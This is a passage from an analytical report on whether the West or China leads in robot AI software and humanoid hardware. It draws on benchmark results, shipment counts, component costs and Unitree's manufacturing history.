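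New objects also caused problems. In one test, a robot had to collect fruit and a drink in a basket, carry them to a refrigerator and put them away. It succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts under familiar conditions, but in only 2 of 15 when the researchers moved its starting position by up to ten centimeters and used kinds of fruit and bottle it had not trained on. In a stove-cleaning task where only the starting position changed, successes fell from 10 to 6. Samples of 15 are small, but a drop from nine to two is hard to attribute to chance, and different fruit is probably among the smallest changes a robot would face in a kitchen.

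AgiBot's GE-Act 2.0 instead uses two networks. The first, a world-action model, predicts in compressed form what the cameras will show over the next moments if the task goes well. The second, an inverse dynamics model, then computes which movements would lead from the present view to the predicted one. The advantage is that the first network can learn from video that has no record of motor commands, and the second can learn from failures, since a fumbled grasp still shows which commands produced which motion.

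AgiBot's researchers tested the model on 100 tasks with new scenes and objects, without letting it practice the individual tasks first. As they increased the demonstration data from 300 to 30,000 hours, the success rate rose from 17.1% to 44.1% on one robot. On a second type of robot, it rose from 13.4% to 31.1%, even though less than 2% of the data came from that type. This result is more encouraging for transfer between robots than Robbyant's keychain example, although AgiBot designed both robots.

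The model seems to be limited more by its physical skill than by its understanding of language. In separate trials it picked out the right object by name, color, shape or position at least 90% of the time. It also tended to succeed more often at skills for which it had more data (a correlation of 0.80). On the first robot, a hundredfold increase in data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, or about 13.5 for each tenfold increase. If that rate held, which is far from certain, reaching 80% success would take around 14 million hours of data.

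Narrow jobs demand much less of robot software. The battery maker CATL says Spirit AI's robots succeed more than 99% of the time at plugging in flexible cables during battery tests, according to 凤凰网's *中国具身智能上半年融资935亿元，制造业优势成训练机器人AI大脑天然试验场* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting. But this is a single repeated task, like Apollo 2's work at Mercedes-Benz.

### How Chinese companies gather data

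Chatbots learned from text already on the internet, but no comparable archive of robot movements existed, so companies have to make one. China is doing this partly by building training centers. *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems* (Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, describes a visit to one in Beijing's Shijingshan district, where dozens of robots practice picking things up. Usually, an operator guides a robot through a task repeatedly while a computer records the camera images and the commands. MERICS lists large centers in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that coordinate data for startups, and AgiBot has built its own.

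Recording people is cheaper, because each worker needs only a camera or a gripper. Spirit AI has hired about 1,000 people to record everyday and industrial movements, according to 凤凰网. If each recorded five usable hours a day, they would match the size of Xiaomi's collection in 20 working days. Any well-funded company could do the same, so having more data may not keep a company ahead for long.

Simulation is even cheaper, and Galbot prefers it. The company used Nvidia's Isaac Sim to build a synthetic collection of grasps for robotic hands. But a simulated object is only as realistic as the programmers' model of it, which is a bigger problem for a bag or a cable than for a solid block.

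Chinese companies hope that data from robots doing paid work will set them apart. Spirit AI has robots working at CATL, and Robbyant has robots filling orders in two Shanghai pharmacies. China's factories could provide many more such workplaces, and the developers can work directly with the manufacturers. For now this looks more like a plausible future advantage than a present one. The large datasets in the Xiaomi and Robbyant papers came from people using grippers, robots used to gather data, and videos of hands, and the papers do not attribute their results to robots doing paid work.

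Reported hours of training data also need careful reading. Robbyant collected about 90,000 hours of robot data and kept 50,000, after discarding jerky movements, recordings with almost no activity, and footage that did not match the robot's logged position. It also discarded half of its human video. 凤凰网 credits the company with 160,000 hours, while the company's paper gives 60,000. Robot makers told Yicai Global, in *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), that the data they buy varies in quality and that collection centers are less complex than real factories. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) described companies advertising their hours as if enough data would automatically produce general intelligence, while a growing number of engineers thought the data shortage was only the most visible problem.

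### Dependence on Nvidia

Besides Isaac Lab and Isaac Sim, Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers that run AI models inside the robot. MERICS found that most major Chinese robotics companies use Nvidia's products in some way, and that UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest module, Jetson Thor. American export controls have focused on data center chips, and Jetson modules lack some features needed for large-scale training. MERICS warns that Washington's attention could shift to the modules as they become more powerful.

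In June 2026 Nvidia and Unitree announced a joint product, the H2 Plus, a standard humanoid for researchers. It has a Unitree body, Nvidia's computer, software and models, and hands from Sharpa, a Singaporean company whose hands Google also uses. In *Balancing robot brawn with robot brains* (2026), a column in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Lan Xinzhen welcomed the robot as proof that China and the United States need each other, but also called it a wake-up call. Lan recalled that Chinese companies had made the world's computers and phones while American companies kept the profitable chips and software, and feared the same would happen with robots. This view is close to Semafor's division between Western brains and Chinese bodies.

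China has a partial substitute for the chips that train models. The Beijing Academy trained RoboBrain 2.5 twice, once on 512 Nvidia processors and once on 1,024 from the Chinese company Moore Threads. Both versions averaged 75.82 on five tests of spatial reasoning in images. On a harder test of planning a complete path without collisions, the Nvidia version scored 44 and the Moore Threads version scored 36, though the Moore Threads version did better on some other tests. The experiment shows that Chinese chips can train a mid-sized reasoning model, though this run used twice as many processors. The Chinese chips used for training don't replace the computer inside the robot or Nvidia's simulators.

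Chinese developers rely much less on American language models. Xiaomi, AgiBot and the Beijing Academy built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Robbyant used it to label data. Some smaller components are American. AgiBot and Robbyant drew on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and the Beijing Academy used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some of its training examples. Meta publishes DINOv3's weights, so the US government would find it much harder to withhold than Jetson modules.

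### What Chinese developers say about the gap

People in China's robot industry acknowledge that software is a weakness. "The brain is indeed the weakest link in the complete robotics stack," said Gao Yang, a co-founder of Spirit AI, in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) reports that experts at Shanghai's AI conference in July said Chinese robot companies lacked both a good "brain" and enough data.

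These remarks are weaker evidence of a Western lead than they seem, because Gao was comparing the robot's brain with the rest of the robot, not with the brains of American robots. Experts at Beijing's World Robot Conference in August estimated that AI for robots is at least five years behind language models, but that estimate doesn't compare the two countries either. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports that Zhang Jianzhong, the head of Moore Threads, considered the shortage of physical data, which American developers also need, an even greater obstacle than the size of models or the computing they need. The Reuters report does compare the countries, and says that American companies lead in "some advanced robot AI systems". Georg Stieler, the adviser who worried about the ban's effect on startups, called the strongest Chinese companies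 credible competitors.

Investors and robot makers are now putting more money into the problem. Chinese companies in the field raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. Dermot McGrath, a technology consultant in Shanghai, told Reuters that robot makers had become convinced that their profits would have to come from the robots' software because hardware prices were falling. UBTech has offered a chief scientist a package worth up to 124 million yuan. Unitree, best known for its acrobatic robots, has about 30 researchers working on how objects move in the physical world.

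Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, thinks the industry may be approaching its "ChatGPT moment". His proposed test is whether a robot can complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places from spoken instructions alone. Xiaomi's largest model came within a percentage point of completing 80% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, but the tasks were just four chores, and it had been trained on all of them.

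## Do tests show a Western lead in robot software?

A "lead" in robot software could mean the most capable single system, the best scores when outsiders give every model the same tasks, or the most useful work done in factories, shops and homes. A developer can lead by one of these measures and not the others. For example, a laboratory can have a brilliant prototype but no customers, while a company with mediocre general software can have robots that do one job in a battery factory correctly almost every time.

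The promotional videos behind Semafor's claim are evidence only of ability, and weak evidence, because whoever makes a video chooses the task, the room and which take to show. Google also published success rates, but it chose the tasks and ran the trials, which outsiders without early access can't repeat. Chinese results often have the same problem. Xiaomi, for example, ran its own test against Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

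### Why robot models are hard to compare

Robot models are harder to compare than chatbots because someone has to put every object back after each attempt, and small differences in lighting, camera position or the surface of the table can change the result. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from universities in China, the US and elsewhere, the evaluator sees a transparent picture of the correct layout over the live camera view and moves the objects until the two match. Three people who don't know which model they are watching then score each trial.

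Differences between robots also make scores harder to interpret, because a good model can score badly if it is poorly adapted to the robot. For the real-robot part of RoboDojo, the organizers trained every model themselves on the same 100 demonstrations per task. That is fair in one sense, but a company's own engineers might get better results from its model.

Real trials are also slow, so there are usually few of them. Suppose a model completes a task in 7 of 10 attempts. The standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* attempts is

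√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/10) ≈ 0.145

or 14.5 percentage points. A 95% interval, calculated by a method suited to small samples (Wilson's), runs from about 40% to 89%. With 14 successes in 20 attempts, it still runs from 48% to 85%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

Rankings based on few trials are also unreliable. If one model truly succeeds 70% of the time and another 60%, and each gets ten attempts, the weaker one will finish ahead about 24% of the time and tie another 17%. With 20 attempts each, it will still finish ahead about one time in five. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot models reliably, found the same problem in real data, where 20 evaluations per model were a poor guide to the order of six of the seven models it studied.

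Researchers can run many more trials in simulation than on real robots. Chen and colleagues ran 2,100 simulated attempts for each trained copy of a model, compared with 180 real attempts per model. Evidence is mixed on whether simulated rankings match real ones. *MESA* (2026), a simulated benchmark, produced rankings broadly consistent with those of RoboArena, a real-robot test, and NVIDIA reports a strong correlation between RoboArena and its own simulated ranking. But *AnyRank* found existing simulators and AI-generated video to be only weak predictors of real performance. In its RoboArena data, the overall correlation was high only when one particular model was included. These findings are compatible if simulation can separate good models from bad ones but can't reliably rank models of similar quality. In that case, it would be a poor way to judge a close race between two countries.

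### Chinese and American models on the same tasks

Several public tests include models from both sides. The table gives the highest-placed model from each, leaving out general-purpose chatbots.

| Test | Robots | Ranking as of | Chinese model | Western model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge | Real, 30 tasks | January 2026 | Spirit v1.5: 50.3% success | π0.5: lower |
| RoboArena | Real, one type of arm | 3 June 2026 | Spirit v1.6: 1,924 points | Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy: 1,881 points |
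| RoboDojo, real robots | Three two-armed robots, 18 tasks | 3 July 2026 | InternVLA-A1: 7.2% success | π0.5: 12.8% success |
| RoboDojo, simulation | Simulated two-armed robot, 42 tasks | 4 August 2026 | G0.5: 14.9% success | π0.5: 6.9% success |

Spirit AI's results show how unstable these rankings are. China Daily (2026) reported that the Hangzhou-based company reached first place on RoboChallenge in January. Its model's success rate of 50.33% is consistent with 151 successes in 300 attempts, or ten attempts per task, which implies a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. In July, the same model succeeded in only 1 of 180 attempts on RoboDojo's real robots. RoboDojo is the harder test, since no model did well on it, but π0.5 still succeeded 23 times. Spirit AI's model may have done worse on RoboDojo partly because academics trained it for that test, whereas the company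 prepared its own entry for RoboChallenge.

It also matters who runs a test. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes from researchers at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and Dexmal, a Chinese startup that builds its own robot models. This doesn't mean the results are wrong. According to 智东西's *榜单之外* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the top place has changed hands several times, and the best success rate rose from between 40% and 50% to nearly 70% within a year.

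Nvidia, an American competitor, is one of RoboArena's organizers and developed it with universities including Stanford and Berkeley. According to *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluators choose a task, run two anonymous models one after the other in the same scene, and record which did better. Many such comparisons produce a rating for each model.

When Spirit v1.6 took first place in June, Feng reported that it was 43 points ahead of Nvidia's best model. If the points work like chess ratings, the chance of Spirit's model winning a direct comparison would be

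1/(1 + 10^(−43/400)) ≈ 0.56

It would take roughly 250 direct comparisons just to rule out an even match with 95% confidence. Spirit's result was far from conclusive, and RoboArena marked Spirit's rating as based on a small sample, according to Chris Paxton in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

The ranking had another problem that month. Pertsch (2026) reports in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that RoboArena's maintainers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and changed their procedures. Paxton, a roboticist formerly at Meta, explains that some teams volunteered to evaluate models but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. A team could therefore abandon comparisons that were going badly for its own model. Paxton does not accuse Spirit AI of doing so.

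On RoboDojo's real robots, π0.5 came first with 23 successes to InternVLA-A1's 13, a gap that could just about be due to chance. Expert human operators completed every trial using the same robots by remote control, so the arms were evidently good enough for the tasks, and the software from both countries fell short.

In simulation, Chinese models did better. *XPolicyLab* (2026) puts G0.5, from the Chinese company Galaxea, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 at the top in August, each with about twice π0.5's success rate. A modified version of π0.5 came fourth, also ahead of the original. High scores in simulation can be fragile. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, from the Chinese company Tencent, led in July, but its score on one group of tasks fell from 22.0 to 1.6 when Chen and colleagues changed the objects, lighting, background and clutter, while π0.5's fell from 20.9 to 5.8. By the end of September, a team called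 Simate had taken the lead, according to Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026).

### A larger test on real robots

RoboColosseum is the most useful comparison for this question because it is recent, uses real robots and includes far more trials than the others. A team led from the National University of Singapore ran it from 17 September to 28 October 2026, with up to 30 full-time operators. The sites included offices, homes and food courts as well as factories in China. The team tested three American robot models (π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2) and two Chinese ones (G0.5 and Robbyant's LingBot-VLA 2.0).

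In one half of the study, each model learned from the same 100 demonstrations per task and then made 25 attempts. Each robot had five tasks, such as stacking bowls, closing a laptop or sweeping with a dustpan. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | SO-101 (cheap single arm) | Franka (research arm) | YAM (pair of arms) | Unitree G1 (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (US) | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
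| MolmoAct2 (US) | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 (US) | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| G0.5 (China) | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 (China) | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

This is the strongest evidence for a Western lead from any shared test. π0.5's success rate averaged 85% across the three kinds of arm, compared with 54% for MolmoAct2, 48% for GR00T, 44% for G0.5 and 36% for LingBot. The American models took the top three places, but most of the lead comes from π0.5. Without it, the gap between the countries would be small and would depend heavily on the robot. G0.5 was far better than both remaining American models on the pair of arms and far worse on the Franka. Five tasks per robot is also a narrow basis for a general verdict. GR00T's 20% on the pair of arms includes a task that the operators stopped for safety after nine attempts, counting the rest as failures.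 They stopped LingBot on another task after one attempt.

The other half of the study tested the models on new tasks without task-specific training. Evaluators made up a task from whatever was at hand and compared two anonymous models on it, for a total of 5,699 comparisons. The order changed completely. On the Franka, π0.5 dropped from first to last of the five and G0.5 rose from last to second. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the two halves used different tasks, differently trained versions of the models and different ranking methods, so the reversal can't be attributed simply to some models generalizing well and others learning quickly.

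MolmoAct2 was the strongest robot model in all six categories of this open test, but it had some advantages. RoboColosseum and MolmoAct2 share several authors, and for two of the three arm set-ups, the models had trained on data collected for MolmoAct2. Hiding the models' names from evaluators prevents favoritism in scoring but doesn't remove these advantages. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% on the tasks people rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

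### Chatbots as robot controllers

RoboColosseum's open test also included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7, three general-purpose American models better known for answering questions and writing code. These models use camera images to work out where the arm should go, rather than learning motor commands from robot data. In 901 direct comparisons with specialized robot models, the general models got further 394 times, the specialists got further 265 times, and the rest were ties. On average, Opus and Astra did better than the specialists, and Grok did worse.

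A similar result had appeared in simulation a few weeks earlier. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 22.5% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, a Chinese model that was then the best specialist on the public leaderboard. Astra's advantage came mostly from tasks whose instructions had not appeared in the specialists' training data. It succeeded at 31% of these, compared with 2% for DM0.5. On tasks that required precision, Astra succeeded at 4%, compared with 17% for DM0.5 and 20% for G0.5.

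The confusingly named RoboColiseum, a separate simulated benchmark, shows the same strengths and weaknesses. *RoboColiseum* (2026) lists the specialists Prime-0 and HiDream-O1-Embodied at 77.54 and 76.92 points out of 100. Opus and Astra came close, at 76.28 and 75.99, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026). But on general manipulation, the four American chatbots in that comparison scored 39 to 47 points, while the specialists scored 63 to 66. Astra could work out which object to pick up but still fail to plug a charger into a phone. It was also slow, averaging about an hour to insert blocks in one set of trials.

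These results could eventually favor the United States, whose companies make all the general-purpose models that did well. If understanding unfamiliar requests becomes the main obstacle for robots, a strong chatbot paired with a fast controller might work best, and Google's system already has roughly that structure. This is still speculative, and the tests offer little comparison with China. Neither RoboColosseum nor the four-model comparison on RoboColiseum included a Chinese general-purpose model. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested DeepSeek-Flash, which finished outside the top three, but gave it only ten attempts per task instead of 50.

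### What experts conclude

Opinions on the gap vary. Reuters reported an American lead in some advanced systems, while Georg Stieler's remarks suggest a closer contest. Another view is that there is no clear leader.

Paxton sees no clear winner and thinks "anyone could still 'win' in robotics", mainly because the top models change places from one ranking to another. For example, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy leads on RoboLab-120, Nvidia's in-house simulation, but Spirit's model doesn't appear there because Nvidia's staff choose and run the entries. Paxton was also surprised by how well π0.5 had held up against newer models, and attributes this to the tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data used to train it. If that is right, Physical Intelligence's advantage may shrink as Chinese companies finish collecting their own data.

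VerWey doesn't estimate a gap between models but points to another American strength. Nvidia and Meta release open robot models, hoping that developers everywhere will build on their software, as happened with CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit for its chips. An American company could profit from this even if the best robot model were Chinese.

None of these people gives a figure for the gap. Paxton's view fits the test results best, although it dates from June, before π0.5 got its strongest result, on RoboColosseum. The case for a Western lead depends more on systems that the shared tests don't include.

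### How far each kind of lead holds up

The best argument for a Western lead in ability is Google's control of a whole humanoid. None of the five models in RoboColosseum completed any task on the Unitree G1, even after 100 demonstrations of each task. The tasks included carrying a box, folding a towel and loading a washing machine, and the models met only 13% to 23% of the intermediate goals on average. LingBot and GR00T did best, with almost identical scores. Google reported success rates of 46% to 76% on its own whole-body tasks with Apollo 2. The robots, tasks and training were all different, so the numbers don't measure the size of Google's advantage, but they suggest that Google's model can complete whole-body tasks when freely available models, American or Chinese, cannot.

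Several other Western companies may have strong systems that outsiders can't assess. Figure and Tesla, which both make humanoids, and Skild AI, which makes software for many kinds of robot, are missing from RoboDojo's July results and from RoboColosseum. Nguyen and colleagues find demonstrations from Skild AI and a few other American startups, including Generalist AI and Dyna Robotics, compelling, but say that reliability in real conditions has yet to be shown. Physical Intelligence and Nvidia are easier to assess because outsiders can run their models. Physical Intelligence has the most consistent record on real robots, while Nvidia's varies widely. Its GR00T N1.7 came first on RoboColosseum's cheap arm but succeeded in only 1.7% of trials on RoboDojo's real robots, behind several Chinese models.

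The shared tests probably underestimate the West because Western companies keep their best models private, although Chinese companies can do the same. RoboDojo lists a result as verified only if the developer releases the model and its code. However, a company can have a model tested privately by connecting it to RoboDojo's robots over the internet, without handing anything over. Google could therefore compare its software with Chinese models on the same robot arms and publish the results.

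The tests don't show a general Western lead. The results are better explained by who prepared the models. Spirit AI came first on RoboChallenge and RoboArena, where developers submit their own entries. When academics adapted every model using the same 100 demonstrations per task and tested them on real robots, π0.5 came first on RoboDojo and on two of RoboColosseum's three kinds of arm. This suggests that π0.5 is an unusually good starting point for other people's work, which is more impressive because the model dates from April 2025. But this is one company's success, and RoboColosseum did not include some of the newest Chinese models, such as Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and Spirit v1.6.

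No shared test measures how well robots do useful work. The only figures come from the companies themselves and cover single jobs, such as those done by Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz and Spirit AI's robots at CATL. A fair comparison would need to measure how many items the robots handle in a shift, how often a person has to step in, and how much the whole arrangement costs.

A contest that Robbyant held in Shanghai in November gives some idea of how much work it takes to get a model to do a particular job. Fifteen teams had 48 hours to make LingBot-VLA 2.0 sort fruit and vegetables, put away cosmetics and clear a table. One of the top three teams told 智东西 that after training on the official data alone, its model succeeded only about 10% of the time. The team retrained the model on the robot's failures about seven times and added more than 700 new recordings. The winners found that the robot's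 arm sagged as it reached forward, so they measured the error at different distances and wrote a correction for it.

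## Why does China make most humanoid robots?

The US and China are much less closely matched in robot hardware than in software. Chinese companies make the large majority of the world's humanoid robots by every published count. The most commonly quoted figure, 85%, is a fair rough guide, although what it measures varies between reports.

In research announced on 14 January 2026, the British bank Barclays counted about 15,000 new "installations" of humanoids in 2025 and credited China with 85% of them, according to Wright (2026) in *AI gets physical*. Barclays' *Equity Gilt Study 2026* (2026) calls them "deployments". By July, the Associated Press report on ABC News was using 85% for both China's share of deployments and Chinese robots' share of the world market. These shares can differ because a humanoid sold by the Chinese company Unitree to a Boston laboratory counts toward Chinese robots'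 market share but is deployed in the United States.

Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* cites a report that China made more than 90% of the humanoids produced in 2025 and accounted for about 75% of deployments. MERICS similarly puts Chinese production at 12,800, or about 90% of the total. The 90% figure is probably the better measure of who made the robots that year.

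### The latest counts

Four organizations have published counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports the figures from Smart Analytics Global, Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports those from IDC, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the Chinese industry alliance's figure. Counterpoint Research published its own count in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

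| Counter | Humanoids shipped | AgiBot | Unitree | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | At least 86% |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | – | 77.9% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone | – | – | – |

The 86% is the combined share of the top five companies in Counterpoint's ranking, all Chinese, so China's full share must be higher. IDC's lower figure of 77.9% probably measures the share of robots shipped to China. If it measured the share made by Chinese companies, foreign companies would have shipped about 5,500 humanoids in six months, but Smart Analytics Global's count implies they shipped fewer than 600.

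Some of the disagreement over totals may come from the definition of a humanoid. Counterpoint, for example, includes Galbot, which sells two-armed robots on wheels. Analysts also revise their figures. In January, CGTN (2026) reported that the consultancy Omdia had counted 4,200 Unitree humanoids for 2025, behind AgiBot's 5,100. Omdia later raised its Unitree figure to more than 5,000, and Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) ranks Unitree first in the world with more than 5,500.

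Production is growing fast, whichever count is right. Even the lowest half-year total exceeds the 16,000 robots installed worldwide in all of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for all of 2026.

American companies make far fewer humanoids. Omdia estimated a few hundred each, or fewer, for Tesla and Figure in 2025. BSIC, a student investment club in Milan, says Figure had shipped 150 commercial units when investors valued it at $39 billion. Few public figures exist for Agility, Apptronik, 1X or Boston Dynamics, but no American company is in the top five of Counterpoint's ranking for the first half of 2026. Leju Robotics came fifth with 650 humanoids shipped, so if Counterpoint covered the American makers fully, none of them shipped more than that.

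### Taking a humanoid apart

According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, the parts of a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. Actuators account for 40–60% of that, sensors for 10–20%, computers for 10–15%, and the frame and battery for 5–10% each.

A rotary actuator, the kind in a shoulder or an elbow, contains a motor and a gear reducer. Current in the motor's copper coils pushes against permanent magnets and makes the motor spin, quickly but with little twisting force (torque). The reducer trades speed for torque:

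joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

Suppose a robot's knee needs 60 newton-meters of torque. With a strain-wave reducer, a compact and precise type of gearbox that might have a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 88%, the motor must supply about 0.7 newton-meters. With a simpler planetary gearbox that has a ratio of 10 and an efficiency of 96%, the motor must supply about 6.3, nine times as much. Torque rises roughly in proportion to current, and heat rises with the square of current, so the same motor would produce more than 80 times the heat, and a robot with low gearing therefore needs bigger motors.

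Other joints use linear actuators, in which a screw converts the motor's rotation into a straight push. The table below lists the suppliers McKinsey names and the shares of manufacturing capacity from McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*.

| Part | What it does | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | Give the motor its torque | China 90%, Japan 3%, US 3% |
| Strain-wave and similar reducers | Multiply torque in a small space | Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) |
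| Planetary roller screws | Push heavy loads in a straight line | SKF (Sweden) and a few Asian specialists |
| Precision bearings | Let the joints turn smoothly | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% |
| Encoders | Measure the angle of each joint | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% |
| Power electronics | Control the current to the motors | China 30%, Japan 20%, South Korea 15% |
| Force sensors | Measure how hard the robot pushes | ATI Industrial Automation (US), OnRobot (Denmark) |
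| Battery cells | Store energy | CATL (China), LG and Samsung SDI (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) |
| AI computer | Runs the models on board | Mostly Nvidia (US) |

China dominates only the magnets, and it depends on other countries for some precision parts. MERICS reports that Schaeffler of Germany and the Japanese companies THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for exact positioning. It also cites a Chinese ranking of competitiveness in motors, reducers, screws and sensors, which gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The US therefore has a much bigger problem if it wants only American parts than if it buys from allies.

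Hands are expensive because they contain many small actuators. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its third-generation hands. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to leverage EV experience and Chinese partners to ace humanoids market* estimates that the latest Optimus costs over $60,000 to make and that the hands account for nearly 20% of the cost of its parts. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that a price war in China has halved the cost of robot hands, although the prices of precision components have been harder to cut.

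### What Chinese parts save

Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for a humanoid robot in 2025 cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them, according to *Humanoid Buy #2* in the newsletter Trader Joe (2026). The parts are therefore about 2.8 times as expensive without Chinese suppliers.

Actuators alone are unlikely to explain the cost gap. At 40–60% of the parts bill, Chinese actuators would cost $18,000 to $28,000, and non-Chinese ones would have to cost four to six times as much to account for the whole difference. More likely, nearly every part costs more outside China, partly because suppliers there make robot parts in small batches.

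The estimate must describe a more capable machine than Unitree's G1. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) gives Unitree's average selling price as about $25,000 and its gross margin as roughly 60%, which implies that a robot costs about $10,000 to make. If the 2.8 ratio also applied to that design, making it without Chinese parts would cost about $28,000, more than Unitree's average price.

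Other comparisons show smaller gaps. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* (March 2025) that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the US as in China. It added that parts labeled as American still depend heavily on Chinese components and materials, so building the arm without them would cost even more. In *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, Chan (2026) of the Associated Press cites another Morgan Stanley finding, that Chinese humanoids are on average at least 20% cheaper than foreign ones. That gap may be smaller because many foreign makers also buy Chinese parts.

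Whether an extra $84,000 is too much depends on the buyer. A factory might accept it for a robot that could do a full-time job, since it comes to about $17,000 a year over five years. A university laboratory that wants ten robots for experiments would need another $840,000.

### How Unitree became so cheap

Most of the causes of China's lead are visible in Unitree's history. The company began with quadrupeds. Its first commercial model cost $45,000 in 2018, and the cheapest version of its current one costs $1,600 (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026, *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*). Unitree could use the same kind of actuators, suppliers and production methods for humanoids, so by the time it sold one, it had spent years making actuators, the most expensive part, in volume.

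Unitree also chose an actuator that is easy to make. It pairs a large motor with a low-ratio planetary gearbox, which suppliers can cut on ordinary machines, whereas a strain-wave reducer takes about 13 steps to make. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the simpler design can be up to 80% cheaper. Part of the price gap between Unitree and its Western rivals therefore comes from engineering choices that a Western company could copy.

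The drawback was that the motors overheated. Early G1s could hold two kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds, and after a few minutes of lighter effort they needed about half an hour to cool. Unitree reshaped the magnetic parts so that the motors ran more smoothly, packed in more copper to reduce resistance, and added a fan around the pelvis. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the actuators are now nearly good enough for regular work, but they had no endurance tests to confirm it.

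Such rapid redesign depends on having suppliers nearby. SemiAnalysis compares humanoids to drones. DJI could get almost any drone part from a factory in Shenzhen within hours, while GoPro, its American competitor, designed in California, manufactured in Asia, and waited several weeks for each new version. Humanoid makers in China now have a similar advantage, with around 200 companies in the country and specialized makers of motors and gearboxes in every province, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

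Many of those suppliers grew by supplying electric carmakers. Electric cars and humanoids both need batteries, motors, power electronics, cameras and bearings, and China built more than 12 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2024. Carmakers have also moved into robots themselves. According to MERICS, GAC puts batteries derived from its cars into a humanoid, and XPeng's humanoid navigates with algorithms from self-driving cars. State subsidies have also helped.

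Advanced factories explain less of China's lead in making humanoid robots than one might expect. In *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, the entrepreneur Josef Chen (2026) describes a floor full of people using old-fashioned machines to wind copper wire onto motors, and only one or two automated lines. Unitree made almost 32,000 robots in 2025, most of them quadrupeds. Its machinery had a book value of about $1.7 million, or roughly $50 per robot made that year. Labor made up 8% of the cost and materials 82%.

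Wages still matter. Josef Chen estimates that if Unitree paid American wages for the same work, labor would rise to about 40% of the total cost and each robot would cost around 50% more. An American company that bought every part from China would still struggle to match Unitree's costs if it assembled robots by hand.

Finally, Unitree sold robots that couldn't yet do useful work, mainly to researchers. Nvidia, Apple and Meta have each bought hundreds of G1s, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Those sales paid for the next round of improvements.

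### Who buys the robots

Few of the humanoids being shipped are for factory or warehouse work, so a large share of shipments does not mean a large robot workforce. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. About 19% were for greeting and guiding people, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. By comparison, China alone produced 556,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025.

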